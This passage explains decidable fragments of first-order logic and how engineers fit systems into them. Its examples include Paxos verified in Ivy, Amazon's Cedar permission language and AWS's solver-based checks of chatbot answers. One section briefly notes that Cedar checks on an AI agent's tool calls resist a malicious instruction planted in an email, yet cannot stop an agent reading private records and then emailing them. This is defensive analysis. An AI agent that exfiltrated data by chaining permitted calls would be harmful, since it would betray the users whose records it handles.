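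3. Delete every unmarked object, and leave the relations among the marked objects unchanged.
4. The formula is still true. In the original structure ψ held for every choice of x₁ to xₙ, including every choice among the marked objects. Its truth for a given choice depends only on relations among marked objects, and those have not changed.

So if any structure satisfies the formula, one with at most m + k objects does (or one with a single object, if m + k is zero). *Separateness of Variables* (Voigt, 2019) states this bound, and the deletion argument is a standard result called the Substructure Lemma.

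To test whether premises entail a claim, a solver applies the bound to the premises together with the negated claim. If any counterexample exists, one exists within the bound, so finding none there shows that the claim holds for every size. The premises must put "there exists" before "for all". The claim must use the opposite order, because negating it swaps the two quantifiers.

For example, write O(x, y) for "x outranks y", and let a, b and c be three people. Suppose that a outranks b and b outranks c. Does it follow that c does not outrank a? The solver receives the premises and the negated claim:

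- ∀x ¬O(x, x)
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (O(x, y) ∧ O(y, z) → O(x, z))
- O(a, b) and O(b, c)
- Negated claim: O(c, a)

There are three names and no "there exists", so the bound is three objects. Grounding produces three instances of the first premise and 27 of the second. These use nine true/false variables, which have 512 combinations. Three of the instances, together with the given facts and the negated claim, rule out all 512. Since a outranks b and b outranks c, a outranks c. Since c also outranks a, a outranks a, which the first premise forbids. The derivation holds even if two of the names refer to the same person, so that case needs no separate check.

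A proof supplies the domain size here, so the claim holds in an organisation of any size, even an infinite one. In the signing example, the user chose the domain size, and a result for two officers failed as soon as the company hired a third.

### How "for all, there exists" removes the bound

Adding the premise that everyone is outranked by someone, ∀x ∃y O(y, x), breaks step 4 of the proof. If only a, b and c remain after the deletion, the person who outranked a is gone, so the new premise is false of a.

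Solvers usually replace such a "there exists" with a function, a step called Skolemization that *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) describes. Here f(x) stands for someone who outranks x. The function can be applied to its own results, so the single name a produces f(a), f(f(a)), f(f(f(a))) and so on. Ranks cannot loop back, as the seniority example showed, so no finite domain can contain this sequence. The conclusion that c does not outrank a still holds, but searching small structures can no longer prove a new claim about large ones.

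The pattern is harmless if it links kinds of objects in only one direction. "Every payment has an officer who approved it" introduces a function from payments to officers. With two named payments and three named officers, this function adds at most two more officers, one for each payment. *Paxos Made EPR* (2017), which verifies protocols for keeping copies of data consistent, uses an extension of EPR that allows these "stratified" formulas while remaining decidable and keeping structures finite. Adding "every officer has submitted a payment" introduces a function from officers back to payments. This creates a loop, so the guarantee of finite structures and decidability is lost.

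Every satisfiable formula in the two-variable fragment has a finite structure that satisfies it, but small extensions can remove this guarantee too. *On the satisfiability problem for fragments of the two-variable logic* (2018) constructs a formula over a partial order that only infinite structures satisfy. Even when finite structures exist, they can be too large to find. *Finite Model Reasoning in Expressive Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2017) describes short two-variable formulas with counting, built from one two-place relation and n one-place relations, whose finite structures all have at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ objects. With five one-place relations, that is more than four billion objects, too many for a tool that tries one domain size after another to reach.

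Some languages remain decidable without any guarantee of finite structures. Elad and Shoham extend stratified EPR to allow, under certain restrictions, functions that map one kind of object to the same kind. Their procedure looks for finite descriptions of possibly infinite structures. The integers describe the endless ranks in this way, with "outranks" again read as "is greater than" and f(x) as x + 1. Checking the premise that everyone has a superior then means checking that x + 1 is greater than x for every integer x. They prove that, in several of these fragments, every satisfiable formula has a structure that can be described this way, so when a claim fails, the user can see a counterexample even if it is infinite.

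### Decidable languages with infinitely many values

Linear arithmetic is the most familiar example of a decidable language without a finite domain. Suppose two departments may spend at most 10,000 between them, and the first spends at least 6,000. To check whether the second must spend at most 4,000, a solver assumes the opposite, that the second spends at least 4,001. Adding the two lower bounds gives a total of at least 10,001, which contradicts the limit, so the claim follows. If refunds can make spending negative, infinitely many pairs of amounts satisfy the premises, and the solver has covered them all without listing any.

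The arithmetic of whole numbers with addition and comparison is still decidable with quantifiers. But *Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic and of First-Order Linear Arithmetic* (Voigt, 2019) shows that adding a single one-place relation on the numbers, such as "amount x is flagged", makes it undecidable, because the relation can encode a complete run of a simple computing machine. SMT solvers accept such mixtures, but they may run forever or return "unknown". A designer who wants a guaranteed answer can keep the arithmetic free of quantifiers, or use one of the restricted combinations of EPR and arithmetic that Voigt proves decidable.

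A 32-bit bit-vector has 4,294,967,296 possible values, so its domain is finite. Bit-vector arithmetic matches computer arithmetic, including the way an unsigned number wraps around to zero when it overflows. As a result, "x + 1 is greater than x" is true of every integer but false of the largest unsigned 32-bit value. It therefore makes sense to express a spending policy in linear arithmetic and to model the code that enforces it with bit-vectors.

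### The dispute over restricted languages

Users may need something that a fragment leaves out. In the 1980s this led to a dispute in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how to store facts so that programs can reason from them. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, imagine a robot that has to find out whether it is raining and where its umbrella is. If its reasoning component gets stuck on a hard but unimportant question, the robot gets stuck too. They conclude that a component which other programs call without supervision must be dependable in both correctness and running time. Faster provers cannot guarantee this. A time limit guarantees an answer, but the answer then depends on how the prover works as well as on what the premises entail, so the remaining option is to restrict the language.

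Levesque and Brachman trace the computational difficulty of reasoning to incomplete knowledge. They argue that a language's expressive power determines how much a user can leave unsaid. "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" doesn't specify which one, so a reasoner may have to consider both cases. Brachman and Levesque note in their 2005 slides that thirty such two-way alternatives produce about a billion cases. A database that lists every course, on the assumption that there are no others, has no such gaps, so a program can count a department's courses by counting rows.

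A construction that looks harmless can reintroduce reasoning by cases. Levesque and Brachman study a small language for describing classes, in which a program must decide whether everything that fits one description also fits another. If the language can express "a person whose every friend is a doctor" but cannot narrow "friend" to "male friend", their algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the length of the descriptions. If it can also express "a person whose every male friend is a doctor", they prove that the problem is at least as hard as propositional entailment. Adding "male" introduces an "or", since each friend must be either not male or a doctor.

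Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied to a later version of this argument, drawing on experience with a restricted system called NIKL. They mainly argue that users still need whatever the language cannot state, so they handle it outside the system. NIKL had no "or", so users could not define a legally employable person as someone of working age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant. It also had no "not". A user could declare that "happy" and "unhappy" exclude each other and together cover all emotional states, but NIKL did not use the declaration when it compared definitions, so it merged "unhappy" with "emotional state".

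Two medical programs show the practical effect. XPLAIN explained treatments with the heart drug digitalis, and ABEL explained disorders of the body's acid balance. They used the same notion of cause and shared some software. When developers rewrote both in NIKL, each team invented its own way to record causes, and the programs were no longer compatible. In the new version of ABEL, NIKL could classify fewer than a third of the concepts by their definitions. The others were natural kinds, which have no exact definition in any language, or concepts that NIKL could not express.

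Doyle and Patil also reject guaranteed speed as a standard. NIKL's algorithm took exponential time in the worst case but ran quickly in practice, and a program can always abandon a query that takes too long. They recommend a fully expressive language, reasoning that may miss some consequences, and a manager that weighs the value of each answer against the resources needed to compute it. They do not say how to weigh them.

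Levesque and Brachman prove that there is a tradeoff in their example. Their case for guaranteed speed is weaker for verification, because an auditor can usually wait overnight and can accept "unknown" as an answer. Speed was also hard to guarantee. Bernhard Nebel proved in 1988 that complete reasoning is intractable for every non-trivial description language, including one used by a system that people had believed was fast. Later designers often settled for decidability. OWL 2, the standard description language for the web, has both "or" and "not", and its main version is decidable but far from polynomial.

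Doyle and Patil's evidence comes from a few projects and from languages much less expressive than EPR, but their main point applies to EPR too. Suppose a designer defines the eldest officer as the one older than all the others. Half of this definition is that the eldest officer is older than every other officer, which is a "for all" statement. The other half is that any officer who is not the eldest has a colleague at least as old, which is a "for all, there exists" statement about officers. If the designer omits this second half to stay within EPR, the solver can never conclude from people's ages that Abbott is the eldest. Someone will then draw that conclusion by hand, and the solver won't check it. A system should therefore report, next to each result, which parts of the text its formulas leave out.

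Their remedy suits a diagnostic assistant better than a verifier. A reasoner that misses some consequences does no harm as long as users rely only on the proofs it finds. If they take a missing proof to mean that a conclusion does not follow, they will accept wrong answers. A better remedy, which Levesque and Brachman themselves recommend, is to combine several restricted languages, each with its own specialised procedure, as SMT solvers now do.

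### How much shorter a richer fragment can be

Two fragments can express the same claims even though one needs far longer formulas than the other. Voigt, at Saarland University, studied an extension of EPR called the separated fragment. It allows "there exists" after "for all" as long as the two quantifiers' variables never appear in the same basic statement. Every formula in the separated fragment has an equivalent in EPR.

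For example, let P(x) mean that a human reviewer approved application x, and Q(y) that the software approved application y. The formula ∀x ∃y (P(x) ↔ Q(y)) means that, whatever the reviewer decided about an application, the software made the same decision about at least one application. There are only two possible decisions, so two witnesses are enough, and an equivalent formula fits EPR:

∃y₁ ∃y₂ ∀x ((P(x) → Q(y₁)) ∧ (¬P(x) → ¬Q(y₂)))

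Now suppose the match has to cover twenty yes/no decisions at once. The separated formula grows to twenty short parts, but by Voigt's theorem, any equivalent EPR formula needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 "there exists" quantifiers, because different combinations of decisions need different witnesses.

Nesting the pattern makes the gap far larger. For each n, there is a property that a formula in the separated fragment can express in length proportional to n², while the shortest EPR formula for it has length at least equal to a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. This tower equals 65,536 for n = 4 and has nearly 20,000 digits for n = 5.

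The short formula is easier for a person to read and compare with the original text, but it is no easier to solve. Voigt proves that the worst-case running time for the separated fragment grows like the same towers of exponentials. If a claim nests the pattern only once or twice, it makes sense to write and review the short formula and let a program expand it into EPR, as long as the program can produce a certificate for the expansion or someone has verified its code.

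### What richer rules cost a language model

Richer rules also increase the training a model needs to learn to reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training a language model needs before it can find conclusions by itself in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* Their program generates puzzles with four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows from the stated facts and rules. It builds a proof of a chosen depth for each candidate, then breaks three of them by removing or altering one fact or rule. The properties have made-up names, so general knowledge does not help. The solver Z3 confirmed the answers to 1,000 sampled puzzles from each configuration.

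The puzzles used five rule languages. The simplest had only "if" rules, and the others added "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning until it solved 90 per cent of new puzzles. The number of training steps this took grew as a power of the proof depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for plain "if" rules, 1.67 after adding "and", 1.77 after adding "not", and 2.60 for the full language. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed in the simplest language and multiplied it by about six in the full language.

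This is a different difficulty from the one Levesque and Brachman described. The puzzles mention at most two individuals, so grounding a "for all" rule produces only a few instances and would barely slow a solver. The exact exponents are also uncertain, because they come from small models, a limited range of depths and mostly one training run per setting. The order of the five languages is more reliable, since it held when the researchers varied the accuracy threshold and the measure of training effort.

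Plain "if" rules took the least training to learn but were less useful to train on than the richest language. The model's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.4 to 60.1 per cent after training on the richest language, but levelled off at about 52 per cent with plain "if" rules. After about 100 training steps, the gains were 6.3 and 2.3 points respectively. However, even the models trained on the deepest puzzles did no better than guessing on proofs about three times as deep as those in training. A team can therefore train a model on rich rules and still have a solver check each conclusion in a more restricted language.

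## Redesigning a system so that it fits the fragment

The natural description of a system often falls outside every decidable fragment. It may contain a loop of "for all, there exists" statements, a count, or a chain of unlimited length. Engineers can still get a guaranteed answer if they change the description, write the system in a language without those constructions, or reduce its inputs to a few levels. The solver's result then applies to the replacement, so someone has to show that it also holds for the original.

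A proof about the replacement is also a proof about the original if the new premises allow every situation that the old ones allow and the new claim is at least as strong as the old one. Even then, a counterexample to the replacement may not apply to the original.

### Removing the loops from Paxos

Paxos is a protocol that lets a group of computers, or nodes, agree on a single value even when some of them stop and messages get lost. Google and Amazon use protocols of this family to keep copies of data consistent. It runs in numbered rounds, each with one node in charge:

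1. The node in charge asks the others to join the round. A node that joins promises to ignore all lower rounds from then on, and reports its latest vote if it has cast one.
2. Once a majority has joined, the node in charge proposes a value. If any of the nodes that joined reported a vote, the proposal must be the value from the highest round among those votes.
3. Each node votes for the proposal unless it has joined a higher round. A value that receives a majority of the votes in one round becomes a decision.

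The claim that two decisions never differ covers any number of nodes and rounds, so proving it requires induction. The engineer writes an invariant, a statement that implies the claim, is true at the start and stays true after every step. The solver then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and a step from that state that breaks it. Oded Padon and colleagues did this in *Paxos Made EPR* with Ivy, a verification tool that uses the solver Z3.

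EPR has neither arithmetic nor sets, so the team first replaced the round numbers and the majorities. Rounds became objects with an order that four axioms describe. Majorities became objects called quorums, with a relation for membership and one axiom stating that any two quorums share at least one node. Galois' *Formal Verification of Production Distributed Protocols* (2020) notes that this axiom is weaker than the definition of a majority but strong enough for the proof. A variant called Flexible Paxos needs only that every group that joins overlaps with every group that votes. With ten nodes, it can require eight to join and three to vote, because any eight and any three have a node in common.

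The axiom that any two majorities overlap still has to be proved for real majorities, which takes arithmetic. *Modularity for Decidability of Deductive Verification with Applications to Distributed Systems* (Taube, Losa and colleagues, 2018) proves it in a separate module that uses a different decidable fragment. Two majorities have more members between them than there are nodes, so at least one node must belong to both.

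The loops remained, and even the extended form of EPR forbids them. In the table, an arrow from X to Y means "for every X there exists a Y".

| Statement | Arrows at first | Arrows after the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Any two quorums share a node | Quorum → node | Unchanged |
| Every decision has a quorum that voted for it | Round and value → quorum | Unchanged |
| Before a proposal, every node in some quorum has sent a join message, which reports a round and a value | Node → round and value | None |
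| If a later round proposes a different value, every quorum has a node that left the earlier round without voting for the earlier value | Round, value and quorum → node, round and value | Round, value and quorum → node |

At first, arrows led from rounds to quorums, from quorums to nodes, and from nodes back to rounds. The last statement also added an arrow directly from rounds to rounds, because "left the earlier round" meant that a join message existed for some higher round.

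The team removed the loops with two derived relations. Each records whether something exists, so the formulas no longer need an existential quantifier to express it. Joined(n, r) means that node n has sent a join message for round r, whatever vote it reported. Left(n, r) means that n has joined a round higher than r. With these relations in the formulas, no arrow leaves the nodes, so no loop can form.

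This is sound only if the records stay accurate and the rewritten rules have the same effect as the old ones. Ivy generates the updates to the records. When n joins r, the model sets Joined(n, r) to true, along with Left(n, r′) for every r′ below r. The paper proves that the records then always match their definitions. For each rewritten rule, either the new rule is clearly equivalent to the old one or the solver checks that the two agree in every state the protocol can reach.

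The solver cannot use the full definition of Joined, however, because the half that reads "if Joined(n, r), then a message exists" would bring back the loop. Without that half, Z3 raised a false alarm. It found a state in which a node had voted for one value in round 1 and Joined recorded that the node had moved to round 2, but no join message existed. The proposal rule was based on past votes recorded in join messages, so without any it allowed a different value. The real protocol never reaches such a state. The team therefore rewrote the rule to use the votes themselves. They used an additional invariant to prove that both versions select the same vote, since join messages record votes accurately and a node that has joined a round no longer votes in lower ones. The proof succeeded after they added two more facts about the records, neither containing "there exists".

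In another variant, Stoppable Paxos, nodes can agree to shut the protocol down. Its published rule for proposals did not fit EPR, so the team substituted a more permissive one and showed that it allows everything the published rule allows. The permissive version never produces conflicting decisions, so the published version doesn't either. This argument would not show that the protocol can reach a decision, because the run that reaches it might be one that only the new rule allows.

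### What the redesign costs

On a laptop, Z3 checked the redesigned versions of Paxos and five variants in 1.0 to 4.7 seconds on average, and no run timed out. It never finished on the original descriptions unless the team limited the domain. Even with only two values and sixteen rounds, nine out of ten runs for basic Paxos exceeded the five-minute limit.

People have to supply five inputs: the model, the derived relations, the rewritten rules, the invariant that justifies the rewriting, and the main invariant. Finding the derived relations is the most creative step, but the team could reuse them across the variants with small changes. For comparison, they proved Paxos in Isabelle, a general proof assistant, in about 200 lines. Finding the invariant was about as hard as in Ivy. The work in Ivy was then finished, but in Isabelle an experienced user still had to break the argument into steps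 that the automated provers could handle.

Taube and colleagues extended the method from designs to running programs. They split each program into modules, each with its own decidable fragment, and Ivy warns the user when a condition falls outside its module's fragment. Verifying an implementation of Raft, a protocol similar to Paxos, took about three person-months. Verifying Multi-Paxos took about two, starting from a finished proof of the design. IronFleet, an earlier project that used undecidable logics, took 3.7 person-years. The method accounts for only part of the difference, because IronFleet verified more features and a second system, and Ivy's own developers did the work on Raft and Multi-Paxos.

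Some properties cannot be expressed in a decidable logic. Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues found that earlier tools offered only awkward ways to prove these by hand, so they built a verifier called Veil inside the proof assistant Lean. NUS Computing's *Veil* explains that the verifier sends its conditions to Z3 or cvc5, and that the user can finish the proof in Lean if the solvers fail. An engineer can choose between adding another derived relation and writing one manual proof, depending on which takes less work. Veil can also run a protocol on small examples, and Sergey (2026) reports that it lets AI systems search for the invariant. The solver rejects wrong suggestions, so they do no harm.

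### Cedar: a restricted language for permissions

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for rules about who may do what. Its designers left out the constructions that would prevent a solver from analysing the rules, so policy authors don't have to redesign anything. Two policies for the payment example might read:

```
permit (principal in Group::"officers",
        action == Action::"approve", resource)
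when { resource.amount <= 10000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { resource.requester == principal };
```

Officers may approve payments of up to 10,000, but nobody may approve a payment they requested. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

Cedar has no loops, recursion or user-defined functions. A policy cannot iterate over a set, count its members, or look up anything beyond the request and the data that comes with it, and it can match text only with simple wildcards. Each policy therefore refers to a fixed number of objects, and a compiler can turn it into a formula without quantifiers. Cedar handles nested groups without following chains of unlimited length, because it works with the full set of groups that each person belongs to, directly or indirectly. This stored record replaces a "there exists"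 in the formula, as in Paxos. The compiler adds the rules about nesting only for the objects that a policy mentions.

A solver can then answer questions about every possible request, such as whether anyone could approve their own payment. It can also compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request that one allows and the other denies.

Amazon's engineers modelled Cedar in Lean and proved three main results: the rule for combining "permit" and "forbid" works as described, a policy that passes Cedar's type checker causes no type errors when it runs, and the solver's formula has a solution exactly when a matching request exists. The proofs apply to the Lean model, but the production code is in Rust. The engineers check that the two agree by testing them on large numbers of random inputs, not by proof.

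Cedar policies cannot express "at least two officers have approved this payment", which needs a count, or "nobody approves more than three payments a day", which needs a history. Instead, the application usually computes the number and passes it to Cedar. The solver then checks every possible number, but it cannot detect that the application has counted the same officer twice.

An analysable policy may still differ from what its author meant. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied this problem in the policy languages of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, not in Cedar. Their tool summarises the requests that a policy allows as a short pattern, such as all files in a folder that end in ".mp3". In a user study, it raised accuracy from 39 to 93 per cent on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. A language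 model shortens the pattern, and the tool rejects the result if it differs too much from the exact pattern. A shortened pattern that passes can still be slightly wrong, so a reviewer should use the exact one for critical permissions.

Amazon also uses Cedar to limit what AI agents can do. In December 2025 it introduced policies for AgentCore, its service for running agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools treats each tool call as a Cedar request and checks it before the tool runs. A company can, for example, block refunds above 500 dollars. The check happens outside the language model, so a malicious instruction in an email cannot switch it off. But Cedar evaluates each call separately. An agent that may read customer records and send emails can do one after the other, and Cedar cannot check whether the email contains private data unless the application tracks this itself.

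### Programming languages with the limits built in

Bosque applies the same idea to general programming. According to Bosque's *Compactly Solvable Languages*, most of the language maps directly to theories that solvers handle well, such as linear arithmetic for x + 5. Lists and maps do not fit any decidable theory, so the checker limits the size of the inputs. If it finds no errors, that rules out errors only for inputs within the limit, as with Alloy's scope.

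Type systems can go further and admit only constraints that a known procedure always solves. *Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes Clef, a language whose compiler works out physical units and represents each one by whole-number exponents. Force has the exponents 1, 1 and −2 for kilograms, metres and seconds, and so does mass times acceleration, so a program may subtract one from the other. Mass times velocity has 1, 1 and −1, so the compiler rejects subtracting it from force. Multiplication adds exponents and division subtracts them, so every program produces equations of the same simple kind.

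Programmers don't need derived relations or invariants for this, but they get answers only to questions that the types can express. For example, the units are correct in both F − ma and F − 2ma, although the second contradicts Newton's second law. Haynes handles richer questions separately, using solvers to check numerical ranges and memory use, and a library of proved theorems to cover common patterns in distributed programs. Comparisons between whole runs still need annotations from the programmer. The paper is a developer's account of their own design, some of it only proposed, and it does not measure how many real programs work without annotations.

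### Reducing the inputs to four levels

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) makes a judgement checkable by restricting its inputs. It describes a program that rates how feasible each of 54 attack techniques is against an AI project. The techniques come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and mitigations by the research organisation MITRE. An assessor inspects the project's files and scores each security control from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). The program then calculates each mitigation's strength from these scores, using only minimums and maximums.

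Each technique has core mitigations, which nothing else can replace, and optional ones. Four rules turn their strengths into a feasibility level from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for an attacker. Written out, the rules depend on just two numbers:

| Weakest core mitigation | Level if the weakest optional one is 0 | Level if it is 1 | Level if it is 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
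| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The evaluation used fifteen controls, which have about a billion possible combinations of scores. To verify a property for all of them, a solver searches for a violation:

- Boundedness: a combination that produces a strength or level outside 0 to 3.
- Totality: a combination that none of the four rules covers.
- Agreement with the declared rules: a combination for which the program returns a level whose rule does not apply, or misses a higher level whose rule does.
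- Monotonicity: two combinations, one at least as strong as the other on every control, where the stronger one gets a higher feasibility level.

The researchers ran 302 such searches and found no violation. The searches can catch small mistakes in the rules. For example, the rule for level 1 applies when all core mitigations are at least 2 and either some core mitigation is exactly 2 or some optional mitigation is exactly 1. If a programmer left out the condition on optional mitigations, no rule would cover a technique whose core mitigations are all at 3 and whose weakest optional mitigation is at 1, and the totality search would return this case.

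A reader can confirm from the table that the published rules are total and monotonic, because every cell has a level and the levels never rise from left to right or from top to bottom. The searches are more useful for finding mistakes in the program and in later edits to the rules.

A program can be bounded, total and monotone and still give wrong ratings. One that always returned 3 would have all three properties. In one test, the researchers treated every control as mandatory, and all 54 techniques came out at level 3 in all five projects, even after simulated improvements. The mitigation scores also depend on the assessor. Two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one level only once. Huang and colleagues consider such differences unlikely to dominate the results, but a single core mitigation at 0 is enough for the highest feasibility level, and in seven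 of the twelve disagreements only one assessor gave a 0.

A scale can even run in the wrong direction. In the list of controls, the entry on untrusted input runs from "closed" at 0 to "fully open" at 3. The evaluation did not use this control, but if a later version used its score without reversing it, opening a system to anyone would count as an improvement, and the monotonicity search would not detect the error.

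### A procedure and a warning sign

Suppose an auditor wants to show, for companies of every size, that no chain of sign-offs leads back to its starting point. The auditor cannot state this in first-order logic, so has to replace the claim. A good replacement is to rank the officers and state that they sign only for people below them. This fits EPR and excludes loops of every length, because a chain that always goes down cannot return to its start. "No two officers sign for each other" also fits EPR but is too weak, because it allows a loop from Abbott to Baker to Cole and back to Abbott. The ranking claim is stronger than the original, so it may fail for a harmless arrangement if the auditor has chosen the wrong ranks.

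The same approach works for larger systems:

1. Write the original description and claim in unrestricted logic, and keep them for comparison even if no solver can handle them.
2. Find what falls outside the fragment: loops of arrows, counts, chains and arithmetic.
3. Replace one construction at a time, for example a "there exists" with a derived relation, numbers with an order, or a set with an axiom about it.
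4. Prove that each new premise is no stronger than the old one and each new claim no weaker. If a proof is out of reach, list the replacement as an assumption that someone has to check.
5. Break the original system on purpose, in the way that the claim is supposed to exclude, and run the check again.

If the check still passes after the last step, the rewrite has probably dropped the property of interest. For the auditor, the three-officer loop is a good test because it immediately exposes the weak replacement. For Paxos, an engineer can delete the axiom that quorums overlap. Two separate groups could then decide on different values, so if the check still passes, either it isn't testing agreement or its premises contradict each other. For the Cedar policy that requires two approvals, the test is an application that counts one officer twice. Cedar's analysis still passes because the property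 now depends on the application's code, which needs its own check.

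## Translating ordinary language into the fragment

An exhaustive check starts from formulas, but the rules are usually written in a handbook or contract, and the claims are often in a chatbot's reply. A person or a language model has to translate both into formulas first. The solver cannot detect a bad translation because it never processes the original text.

The officers' second rule requires at least one officer to sign off each officer's payments. Suppose someone gets the direction wrong and translates it as ∀x ∃y S(x, y), which means that every officer signs off somebody's payments. Unlike the swapped quantifiers discussed earlier, this mistake does not contradict the other rule. The premises are still satisfied by 27 structures, and the claim about a mutual pair is still true in 25 of them and false in two, so nothing in the solver's report looks odd. But the wrong formula excludes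 nine arrangements that the real rules allow, those in which one officer signs for nobody, and allows nine that the real rules forbid. If the auditor next checks whether every officer must sign for somebody, the solver will wrongly report that the rules require it.

### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, that automates both the translation and the check. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service tests a chatbot's answers against it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it builds the formal policy:

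1. A program splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules.
2. The program merges variables from different passages if their descriptions are similar enough, and combines the rules.
3. An automatic check looks for contradictory rules and unused variables.
4. People can then review the rules, which fixed templates turn back into plain English, and run test questions.

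Each variable holds a true-or-false value, a whole number, a decimal number or one value from a fixed list. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses parental leave as an example. The variables are isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave, and the rule is that a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible. Each variable has a plain-English description, which AWS considers the most important factor in accurate translation. For example, the description of tenureMonths should explain that two years means 24 months.

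This language has no quantifiers and no relations between objects, so it describes one case at a time, such as one employee's request. To express the officers' rules, it would need a separate variable for each of the grid's nine cells. An and colleagues consider the language sufficient because policies written for people rarely need complicated quantifiers. But it allows rules that multiply unknown numbers together, which puts it outside the decidable arithmetic described earlier. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that rules with such products may exceed the time limit.

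When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. If a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave and the chatbot says yes, P is "isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is 18", and C is "eligibleForParentalLeave is true". A solver compares the translations by meaning, so different wordings of the same condition count as agreement. Each pair of P and C receives a confidence score, the share of the three translations that entail "if P, then C" without contradicting P. By default all three must do so. The solver then tests the pair against the policy's rules, M:

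| Verdict | Condition | Example with the parental leave rule |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply with hundreds of connected claims |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | "Can they take leave?", with no hint of who "they" are |
| NoTranslations | The policy has no variables for the text | A question about the weather |
| Impossible | M entails that P is false | An employee with negative months of service, if a rule excludes this |
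| Invalid | M and P entail that C is false | Full-time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |
| Valid | M and P entail C | Full-time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor its negation | Part-time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |

The solver looks for contradictory premises before it considers approving an answer. They therefore lead to the verdict Impossible, not to a vacuous approval.

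The last row may surprise people who know the handbook, because the rule specifies who is eligible but doesn't make everyone else ineligible. Most readers would read "only" into the rule, which is a kind of closed-world assumption. If the company means "only", someone has to add it to the rule.

An and colleagues use a made-up park-admission policy to show what the solver contributes. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged this answer correct. They took 40 per cent off the low-season fee of $37.50, added a $10 processing fee and 10 per cent tax, and arrived at $35.75. But visitors can pay part of the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar. Using credits reduces the discount to 25 per cent, which raises the pre-tax total to $38.125. The visitor can then pay $15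 of it with credits that cost $9, which brings the total including tax to $35.34. The solver found this case and returned Satisfiable.

Even this verdict depends on how the translator read one phrase. The policy applies the tax to the "final expense", which the translator took to mean the $32.125 that the visitor actually spends. If the phrase means the full fee of $38.125, the total is $35.94 and the chatbot was right, assuming that seniors cannot decline the discount.

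### What an approval leaves out

A Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS illustrates this with the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may approve the claim.

The missing premise does no harm by itself, since the conclusion would still follow if it were added. The error is in the remaining premise, where the translator turned "a fake doctor's note" into "a doctor's note". That premise is false in the sense the school's rule intends. The same can happen with "expired", "alleged", "former" and other words that cancel or weaken the meaning of the noun they modify.

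According to AWS, the service will probably list the phrase "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise. It returns findings without blocking anything, so the application has to read the list and decide what to do. A careful designer would send an approved answer to a person if the list contains anything relevant. If an attacker has manipulated the conversation, the service checks the manipulated version.

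### How many approvals are right

An and colleagues tested ARc on questions and answers about policy documents from ConditionalQA, a public dataset in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They created wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing answers or combining contradictory ones. The resulting set had 563 items, 377 of them valid. They ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the automatic translations of the policies beforehand.

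| Method | "Soundness" | Recall (share of valid answers approved) | Approvals | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 179 | 10 (5.6%) |
| ARc, two of three must agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 205 | 14 (6.8%) |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 344 | 27 (7.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, no solver | 97.9% | 35.4% | 435 | 35 (8.0%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 1,094 | 118 (10.8%) |
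| LINC, which uses a first-order prover | 99.9% | 6.6% | 76 | 1 (1.3%) |

In logic, a sound procedure never proves something that does not follow. An and colleagues instead define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, counting decisions in which the system approved nothing. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4 per cent, and a program that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. They chose this measure because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval, and they also report recall. But a customer who has received an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was 10 times in 179.

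That share depends on the mix of answers, and a third of the test items were wrong by design. If 95 per cent of a chatbot's answers were right and ARc's error rates stayed the same, about one approval in 160 would be wrong. The rates may well differ in practice because, as An and colleagues acknowledge, answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes.

Requiring three matching translations reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. Approving a random 179 of the original 344 answers would have left about 14 wrong approvals, so most of the reduction came from approving fewer answers. LINC is even more cautious. It translates into first-order logic and takes a vote over several attempts, but it could not formalise the exchange in 696 of the 1,689 runs.

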